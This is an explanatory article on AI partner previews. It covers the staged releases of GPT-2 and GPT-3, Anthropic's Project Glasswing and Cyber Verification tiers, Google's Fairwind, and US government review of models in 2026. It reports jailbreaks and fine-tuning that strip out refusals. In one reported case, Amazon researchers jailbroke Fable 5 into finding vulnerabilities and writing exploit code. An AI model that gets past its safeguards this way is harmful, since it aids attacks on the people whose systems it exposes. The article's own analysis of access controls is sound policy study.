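# Partner previews: releasing general-purpose AI systems to selected organisations before commercial launch

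## What a partner preview is and where the practice comes from

A partner preview is a period in which only selected outside organisations may use a new AI model, before the developer sells it to everyone. Companies also call it a closed alpha, a private beta, a limited preview or early access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon all had one in 2026. The practice is older than ChatGPT, and an early version in 2019 involved a model that was not for sale.

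A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including open-ended dialogue, and is not built for a single use. At its core there is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, point out that European Union law treats a model as a component, which becomes a system only when someone adds further parts such as a user interface. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, give the example of ChatGPT, which combines a model with a content filter. The distinction between model and system matters in a preview because a partner who tests a model behind one set of filters has not tested the system that results when the developer changes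 them.

### The usual sequence

The developer's own staff normally use a new model first, trying out versions saved during training, called checkpoints. Pre-deployment evaluation also begins at this stage, with the developer, a government body or an independent group testing the model before wide release. This includes red teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or do harm so that the developer can fix the weakness. The developer then adds safeguards to limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters on outputs and reviews of customers' accounts. Many filters depend on a classifier, a smaller automatic system that labels requests or outputs, for example as likely misuse.

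In a partner preview, a developer gives a small number of outside organisations access to a model, usually through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends requests to the model, which stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The version they test may differ from the one later sold.

General availability is the last stage, when any eligible customer can buy the service under standard terms. Some contracts include a service-level agreement (SLA), in which the developer promises a measurable level of service, such as uptime, and set compensation if it falls short. By this stage the developer has often published a system card, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, or a shorter model card. Real launches don't follow these stages so neatly. For instance, when Anthropic ended its first closed alpha in March 2023, it still asked interested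 businesses to request access.

### Wider access, larger models, reserved capabilities

Staged release means making a system available in steps, each with more users or more capability than the last. A developer can keep the model fixed and gradually give more people access, or it can release larger and more capable versions over time, each open to everybody from the day it comes out. A partner preview takes the first approach.

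People also confuse previews with permanently reserving some capabilities for vetted users, a policy that has no stages. xAI (2025) describes such a policy in its risk management framework, which focuses on requests that could contribute to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. xAI may still let its models respond to these requests from "vetted, highly trusted users", including outside safety auditors and large enterprise customers under contract. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an older, milder case, in which Google limited who could use its image-analysis API to recognise the faces of a particular set of celebrities.

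In a preview, the developer plans to release the model to other customers later, which it does not plan to do under a reservation. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart while the preview is running, and a developer that dislikes what it learns from a preview can turn it into a reservation.

### Why an API makes a preview reversible

A preview is a trial only if the developer can end it, and that depends on where the model is kept. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, also called parameters, a very large set of numbers. Shevlane argues that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can run on a suitable computer. An API separates the two by letting partners use the model without receiving its weights.

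A developer that lets organisations use a model without giving them its weights keeps control over that use. It can require users to log in, monitor their requests, limit how many they make, change the rules, withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, and shut out users who break the terms. None of this works reliably once the weights are released. The developer cannot take them back, and recipients can share them with people it never approved. Recipients can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and so remove refusals that the developer trained in.

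Withholding part of a release does not help much either. Shevlane reports that Microsoft researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, published the model without the final code needed to generate replies. Some users could not generate any text, while others found substitute code online and could use the full model.

Once a model's weights are public, through release or theft, the developer can no longer decommission it, which Gipiškis and colleagues list as a source of risk in its own right. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiered release of open-weight models but acknowledges that their release creates "permanent and widely distributed access". Even a plan to release weights in stages can fail quickly. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, records that Stability AI began in 2022 by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion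 only on hosted servers, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Reversible access provides only limited safety. The developer can cut off a partner, but the partner keeps whatever it has already produced with the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that attackers can steal API keys or use the interface itself to extract information about the model. The arrangement also has a disadvantage for customers, because the developer can change the model behind the API without notice.

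### The gradient of release and the 2024 catalogue

Irene Solaiman led the report on OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 and later moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her 2023 paper replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.
2. Gradual or staged release: the developer releases the system in steps over a set period, as with GPT-2.
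3. Hosted access: users type into an interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Cloud-based or API access: users' own software can query the model, and the developer may allow more, such as fine-tuning. GPT-3 started here.
5. Downloadable: users can run the model themselves, but the developer withholds some components, such as training data.
6. Fully open: everything is available, as with the BLOOM model from the BigScience research community.

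Releasing a system more openly lets more outsiders audit it and keeps power from concentrating in a few rich companies, but a more closed release makes misuse easier to control. Solaiman's reason for staged release is that the developer can use the time between steps to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. She adds that substantial research of this kind takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, which is a useful benchmark for the length of any actual preview.

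In Solaiman's terms, a typical partner preview is gated API access used as one step of a staged release, so it has no single place on this scale. Five of the levels describe how people reach a system, while the staged level describes how that access changes over time. She also treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or downloads.

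Gipiškis and colleagues describe something closer to partner previews in their catalogue for people who write safety standards, under the entry "Gradual or incremental monitored release of model access". The developer first gives a small, selected group of deployers (organisations that use the model in their own products) access through a hosted API, and then admits more. They argue that this lets the developer update or withdraw every running copy with little disruption if a problem appears. It also gives more time to find vulnerabilities, which may cause less harm than they would in a more capable version.

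That last comparison is odd because the entry is about admitting users gradually, but the benefit it cites comes from holding back capability. This confuses the two policies that the phrase "staged release" already blurs. It would have been better to argue simply that fewer users means fewer people exposed to a flaw and fewer who might exploit it. The catalogue labels some measures "experimental", but not this one. Its entries describe measures but not when to use them, so a developer will not learn from it how many partners to admit or for how long.

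A neighbouring entry covers developers that intend to publish weights eventually. They first offer the model through an API, to trusted partners or to the public, and look for dangerous capabilities. They release the weights only if they are confident that the systemic risk is minimal. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also gives phased access as an example of a safety mitigation. In that example, API access starts with registered users and widens after successful monitoring. Registering is much easier than being selected, so a developer could follow the example without holding a partner preview.

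### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first Claude

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the model's four sizes, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI spread the release over nine months to study each size before releasing the next and to give researchers and the public time to adapt.

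To the public, this was a series of ever larger models released to anyone. Shevlane does not count it as structured access, because the smaller models were worse at both harmful and harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. But OpenAI was also running something much like a partner preview. Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface to the larger models, or both. Cornell University examined how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre use by extremists, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin the detection of generated text. In August 2019, when partners had the full-size model but it was not yet public, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the model publicly.

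Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. It released the model even though researchers at Middlebury had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

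OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, but this is weaker evidence for staging than it seems. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, others had released larger models by November, and the company admitted that it could not see what skilled state-backed groups were doing. Without a comparison case, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any misuse.

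On 11 June 2020, OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and kept the model's weights private. OpenAI (2020) explained that it was launching the API "in a private beta rather than general availability" because it could not foresee every consequence of the technology. It named the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet, Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute as users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists more organisations that piloted the API before the launch, including the chatbot company Replika and the legal technology company Casetext. It also reports that the beta was free for its first two months and open only to qualified customers. Applications built on the API had to pass a review before going live, and OpenAI asked how open-ended and risky each one was and who its end users would be.

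The users selected for OpenAI's GPT-3 preview were mostly companies, some of which were building products. Algolia, a launch partner, went on to sell Algolia Answers, a search service that ran on GPT-3. Researchers had a separate academic programme, which had tens of thousands of applicants and at first accepted very few.

Before launching its first Claude model, Anthropic spent a few months testing its systems "in the wild" through a closed alpha with "key partners like Notion, Quora, and DuckDuckGo", according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude* (14 March 2023). Quora offered Claude to users through its chat app Poe, Notion used it in a writing assistant, and DuckDuckGo used it to write short answers to search queries. Members of the public could therefore use a model in closed alpha through a partner's product. Anthropic reported that early customers found Claude "much less likely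 to produce harmful outputs", but gave no figures to support this. Most of the rest of the announcement consists of testimonials from partners and customers.

### Two motives

Developers run previews to learn about risk and to prepare a product. When OpenAI announced its API in 2020, it described the API as both a source of revenue and a way to see what goes wrong when people use AI systems in the real world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview for *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020), "I don't think we could succeed in our mission without doing things like this". The two aims overlap, because a company that offers a chatbot to its customers and the developer both want to know when the chatbot is rude or wrong.

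Partners have less reason to look for harms that would fall on someone else. A note-taking company has good reason to report a bad summary, but hardly any to spend weeks testing whether the model can write extremist propaganda, the kind of work Middlebury did on GPT-2. Even a partner that finds something alarming may hesitate to report it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that auditors with early access could lose it if they share unflattering outputs, and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access. Shevlane has a related concern, that developers decide who may use which capabilities while having a commercial interest in selling them. He proposes putting those decisions inside a wider framework, with standards from governments or independent bodies.

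The motives also conflict over timing, because learning about risk favours a long preview with few users, while a product needs customers. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that developers in a race may cut corners on safety evaluation, especially when losing could ruin them financially. They add that one developer's caution cannot prevent misuse if a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions, because malicious users can switch to that model.

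## How partners are chosen

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a new model to selected partners, for different reasons. OpenAI was about to put GPT-5.5 on sale and wanted to know how well it handled ordinary work. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real use cases before the release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.5*, calls these partners "trusted" and mentions OpenAI's red teamers separately, which suggests that others did most of the testing for dangerous capabilities.

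Anthropic worried that attackers would misuse Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use). Through Project Glasswing, it therefore gave the model first to about 50 organisations, mostly ones that build or maintain software on which many others rely. The preview was unusual because Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. Its longer-term goal was to let its users deploy models of the same class once it had better safeguards, as quoted by the independent developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

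### From invitation to application

Organisations joined Glasswing by invitation. Anthropic's project page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside launch partners. Three run large clouds (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), two design chips (NVIDIA and Broadcom) and two sell security (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The page also mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them.

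On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. The company estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It decided on the expansion after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government.

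Organisations invited to join the expanded Claude Mythos preview had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The US bank Fifth Third Bancorp also received an invitation to Project Glasswing, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026).

Google lets organisations apply to become partners. In July 2026, it began a limited pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model further trained for security work, with governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September. Flynn (2026) reported in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and large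 technology platforms. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs applicants who are not yet Cloud customers to instructions for becoming one.

Fairwind then became the route into the preview of Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model rather than a specialised security model. Google released Carbon to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October, two weeks after its previous model had reached paying users (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google called this group "a subset of cyber defenders" and planned to widen it step by step through Fairwind (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Developers, businesses and consumers were to follow "as soon as possible", with no date given. On 10 November, 13 days after the preview began, Google opened the model to all of them and to scientists (Kavukcuoglu,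 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Anthropic has since started taking applications as well. Security teams apply for its newer Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists apply through a similar programme. Everyone else can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Mythos access, which began as a preview, is now reserved for approved applicants. Anthropic's published rules are still the clearest guide to what a developer checks before granting access.

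### What the developer checks

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides applicants into three tiers, with more checks and fewer users as the permitted work gets more dangerous.

| Tier | Meant for | What the applicant shows about its work | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | A description of the work | None by default | Two days |
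| Red Team Access | Firms and in-house teams that attack systems with the owner's permission | Evidence such as professional certifications, credited discoveries or a redacted test report | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that the Red Team tier blocks | 25 | None set |

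Applicants first identify themselves. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, while an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants then describe their security work. Anthropic wants evidence it can verify itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

Applicants at every tier attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. The two higher tiers also require organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Anthropic enforces some of what applicants attest to in software, rather than relying only on their word. In its API console, the part of a customer's account with the extra access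 stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements.

Location also matters, because Anthropic does not sell to every region. It argues in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that powerful technology should serve "US and allied strategic interests". It may also ban accounts created from unsupported locations, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

Google's checks for Fairwind overlap with these but put more weight on an organisation's past. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises background checks on each applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". A partner may give access only to its internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (simulating attacks to find weak points). It must track how those employees use the model and may not share or resell access.

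The developer chooses the partners in both programmes. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, but it keeps the right to narrow or withdraw anyone's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Applicants who request a higher tier but qualify only for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues.

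Careful selection does not guarantee that only the chosen partners gain access. In its April 2026 bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC) repeated press reports that three people had gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Glasswing was then only weeks old and had about 50 members.

### What each kind of partner supplies

Commercial customers can test a model on real work that the developer could not invent. The partners for GPT-5.5 had their own documents, codebases and staff, and could tell OpenAI where the model failed at paid work. Such partners cost little to recruit because they value early access. However, enthusiastic early customers are not typical, which skews what the developer learns.

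Security defenders also bring private code that outsiders cannot scan. A developer can run its own model on open-source software, as Anthropic did, but it needs Cisco or JPMorganChase to run the model on their code. Defenders also have staff who can tell real findings from false ones and write fixes. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new software before release.

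Some partners are cloud providers through which other partners can use the model. Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many of them already kept their data. All three companies were also launch partners, so they were testing a model that they sold. Under the current rules, Anthropic approves the customer, and the cloud provider then provides access to Mythos about five business days later.

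A reseller's technology can still determine which organisations are admitted. Amazon's service, Bedrock, does not yet let Anthropic staff review requests flagged by automatic monitors, which the Cyber Verification Program requires by default. For now, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules can join. A hospital or bank that relies entirely on Amazon's cloud may therefore be excluded for a reason unrelated to its trustworthiness.

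Academic researchers are the least visible group in the 2026 previews. OpenAI's partners for GPT-2 were universities and institutes, but none of Glasswing's eleven named launch partners is a university. The organisations Anthropic did not name may include some, and it has said future expansions will prioritise "safety testers", infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers.

Academics can now get access, mainly to use the model for their own research. A university can apply to the Cyber Verification Program on the same terms as a company. An individual researcher can also apply, but only for Defense Access and only with a paid Claude plan. Fairwind partners may reverse-engineer software and analyse malware for academic research as well as for defence. Separately, Google Cloud announced that Google DeepMind has offered all 17 US National Laboratories accelerated access to its science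 tools, starting with AI co-scientist, a Gemini-based assistant that helps develop hypotheses.

The three tiers describe security work and relax only the cybersecurity safeguards. These routes therefore suit a computer scientist who wants to analyse a computer virus, but are a poor fit for a psychologist who wants to know whether the model manipulates people. The psychologist has been able to buy access to the underlying model since Fable went on sale, but had to wait during the April preview, when the findings could most easily have changed the release.

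### Who was left out of Glasswing

In April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to Mythos Preview, even though some other government agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA was the most surprising absence, since its job includes helping banks and power plants to defend themselves. In June Defense One (2026) cited a report from the previous week that agency access was imminent. It also mentioned earlier complaints from federal technology leaders that the White House's cyber office had not properly briefed them on using the model to look for vulnerabilities.

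European banks complained early about access to Mythos. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions", as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported. The Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged EU authorities to request access. Only some US banks had it at the time, according to StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access To Anthropic’s Mythos*. The list of launch partners supports their complaint, since all eleven have their headquarters in the United States and one is the country's largest bank.

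Anthropic partly addressed this complaint in June by expanding the preview to organisations from more than 15 countries. But foreign partners' access proved less secure than that of American partners. When a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos that month, the US companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the preview, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, the preview's successor, to a set of US organisations with the US government's approval. A European regulator planning around such a model therefore needs to consider the US government's decisions as well as the developer's.

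The competition worry is strongest among companies that sell security. The consultancy ABI Research accepts that starting with the largest software and cybersecurity companies is practical, because flaws in their products could do the most damage, but objects that this adds to their market power. Forrester, another consultancy, expects in *Project Glasswing* that Anthropic will become a core dependency for many security vendors outside the first group, at least until another developer has a comparable model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had weeks to learn how to work with Mythos while smaller rivals had no access, and later patches don't make up for that head start.

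Anthropic's present rules slightly reduce this advantage. Approval covers a company's work on its own systems, and the company needs separate permission for each customer service or product in which it uses the extra access. The rules also provide a path for small firms. A testing firm without industry accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. These requirements are modest, but this path was introduced six months after Glasswing began.

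### Does the head start justify the choice?

Anthropic defends Glasswing on the grounds that attackers will soon have similar models and defenders should have time to repair important software first. The danger seems real. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that carries out an attack) only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Willison, who was not a partner and so could not use the model, called the restriction a "reasonable trade-off".

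Anthropic's June prediction that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months has also held up reasonably well. By November, its own comparison showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scoring 61% on one cybersecurity benchmark and Mythos 5.1 scoring 61.7%, although the two companies ran different tasks.

Early access helps outsiders when partners fix software that outsiders also use. Anthropic's researchers found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a server by sending it a little data. Everyone who runs OpenBSD can install the fix, which Willison traced to 25 March, about two weeks before the public heard of Glasswing. The same reasoning supports early access for the Linux Foundation, browser makers and the big cloud companies.

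This argument is much weaker for a bank. When JPMorganChase repairs its internal systems, a German bank's customers are no safer, and if attackers get similar models, they will have more reason to target banks that had no head start. For banks, Nagel's argument and Anthropic's both imply that every important bank should have the model early. Anthropic's own test supports this too, because it concerns how many people an attack would hurt, wherever they live. The American list in April is hard to explain by that test alone.

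Carbon's defenders had thirteen days before the model became available to everyone. That was enough time to find many problems, but probably not to fix them all. Google says its security tools can produce a verified patch in minutes, but an organisation still has to review and install it, and Anthropic describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. The short preview also gave partners little lead over their competitors. A longer one would help defenders but make the choice of partners more unfair, so a developer would need a stronger justification for leaving others out.

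The other defence of keeping the group small is limited capacity. A shortage of computing power is a poor reason, though, because a developer can give each partner less. Anthropic already rations Mythos this way. Approved customers on its Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined, after which they pay extra or switch to another model. In its June announcement, Anthropic attributed the delay in general release to missing safeguards rather than a lack of computing power, and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them.

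A shortage of people is a more convincing reason for limiting the number of partners. Somebody has to vet each applicant, and Anthropic is already missing its two-week target for Red Team Access because of high demand. Maintainers also have to read the reports that partners send them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used open-source tool curl, said in the spring that he was spending hours a day on security reports written with AI, many of them really good. Hundreds more partners scanning the same open-source projects would have added to maintainers' workload.

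Still, a lack of reviewers explains why applicants would have to wait better than it explains why access was by invitation only. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. About 200 organisations then had Mythos Preview or an invitation to it, which is roughly one in a thousand at most. Fairwind had more than three times as many partners on the day it launched, though with a cheaper model. Publishing the criteria and letting anyone apply would not have sped up the vetting, but CISA and the German banks would have known what they had to show.

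## Government review before and during a preview

Since June 2026 the US government has helped decide who gets a new model first. On 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of the models most capable of hacking. Within four weeks his administration had forced Anthropic to take two models offline and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Developers, security experts and policy researchers still disagree about how voluntary the review is.

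### What the order provides

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that had no access to Mythos Preview in April. They had to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA.

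The same bodies also had to design a framework together with developers. It gives the government a role at these points in a preview's timeline:

1. While a model is still in development, the developer can ask the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the partner preview begins.
3. Before the preview, the developer and the government can work together to select the trusted partners.
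4. Once the preview has begun, the order provides for nothing more. It sets no length for the preview and requires no approval for general availability.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", which makes the government the first trusted partner. Press reports often place the 30 days before the model's public release instead. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then held a 13-day preview, as long as Google's for Gemini 4 Carbon, everyone else would wait about six weeks.

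The review covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also sets no pass mark and no consequence for a bad result, and it gives officials no new power to delay the launch if they find something alarming.

Under one of its clauses, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under that section but doesn't affect their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department, for example, can use export controls to restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and it used them against Anthropic ten days later.

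### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

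The government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

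Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale. Anthropic had an interest in this result. However, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those that other public models also posed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

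The administration's defence was mostly about the company's conduct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said the company's unwillingness to address them had damaged trust. If that was the real reason, tests on Haiku don't refute it. But it is a poor reason for an export control, which is supposed to depend on what foreign users could do with the technology.

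On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He did not mention any change for Fable 5 in the letter. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, apparently because only a few approved organisations could use it.

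The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought both were extraordinarily strong.

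Anthropic also had to make promises, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three from a letter by Lutnick: to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fails to keep these promises or if circumstances change.

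### The GPT-5.6 rollout

OpenAI was preparing its own launch while Fable 5 was offline. It showed the government its plans and the new models' capabilities in advance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June. The restriction became public the next day in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026), which suggested that government review was not voluntary in practice.

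The preview began on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company started with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. OpenAI did not name the partners, who numbered about 20, a tenth of the number that had tried GPT-5.5 before its release. They could use the models through OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex, or through Amazon's cloud.

The limit applied to the whole GPT-5.6 series, which consists of the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the small, cheap Luna. OpenAI said Terra performed competitively with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy. Restricting Terra therefore seems hard to justify, unless its cyber skills were much better than its general ones. The government may simply have been reacting to a product launch, since the agencies still had until 1 August to set the threshold for a covered frontier model.

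Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it sent officials a list. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (The Next Web, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the same arrangement. Altman's version is probably right, because OpenAI would have had little reason to object to "this kind of government access process" if it had merely sent a list.

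OpenAI objected in the launch announcement, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed to the process as a short-term step because it thought this was the surest path to a wide release within weeks. Altman added on X that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

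OpenAI also gave its own reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Sol did not cross the critical threshold for cyber risk in the company's safety framework, but benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It is therefore unclear how much the government's request changed OpenAI's plans, though 20 partners is very few for a phased release.

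OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The delay was short, but the arrangement went beyond the order in two ways. Under the order, the government and the developer select partners together, but customer-by-customer approval gives the government a veto. The order also contains nothing about asking a developer to delay a general release, and for most customers that delay was the main effect of the request.

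### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. In late July, developers still did not know, among other things, how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model or whether taking part was really voluntary, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The framework is now finished, but the public still has no answers to these questions. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

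Officials discussed the framework with large technology companies at the White House the next day. The framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what its absence left unclear. One of Conner's questions is whether participating developers may still share models with other governments. This could affect testing as well as diplomacy, since the UK's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

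The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. Its announcements in early December concerned a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six US companies signed in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On 3 December the signatories and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four goals of this nonbinding accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). These deadlines do not establish whether a developer's next model is covered or who may join its preview.

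### Who gains from secret rules

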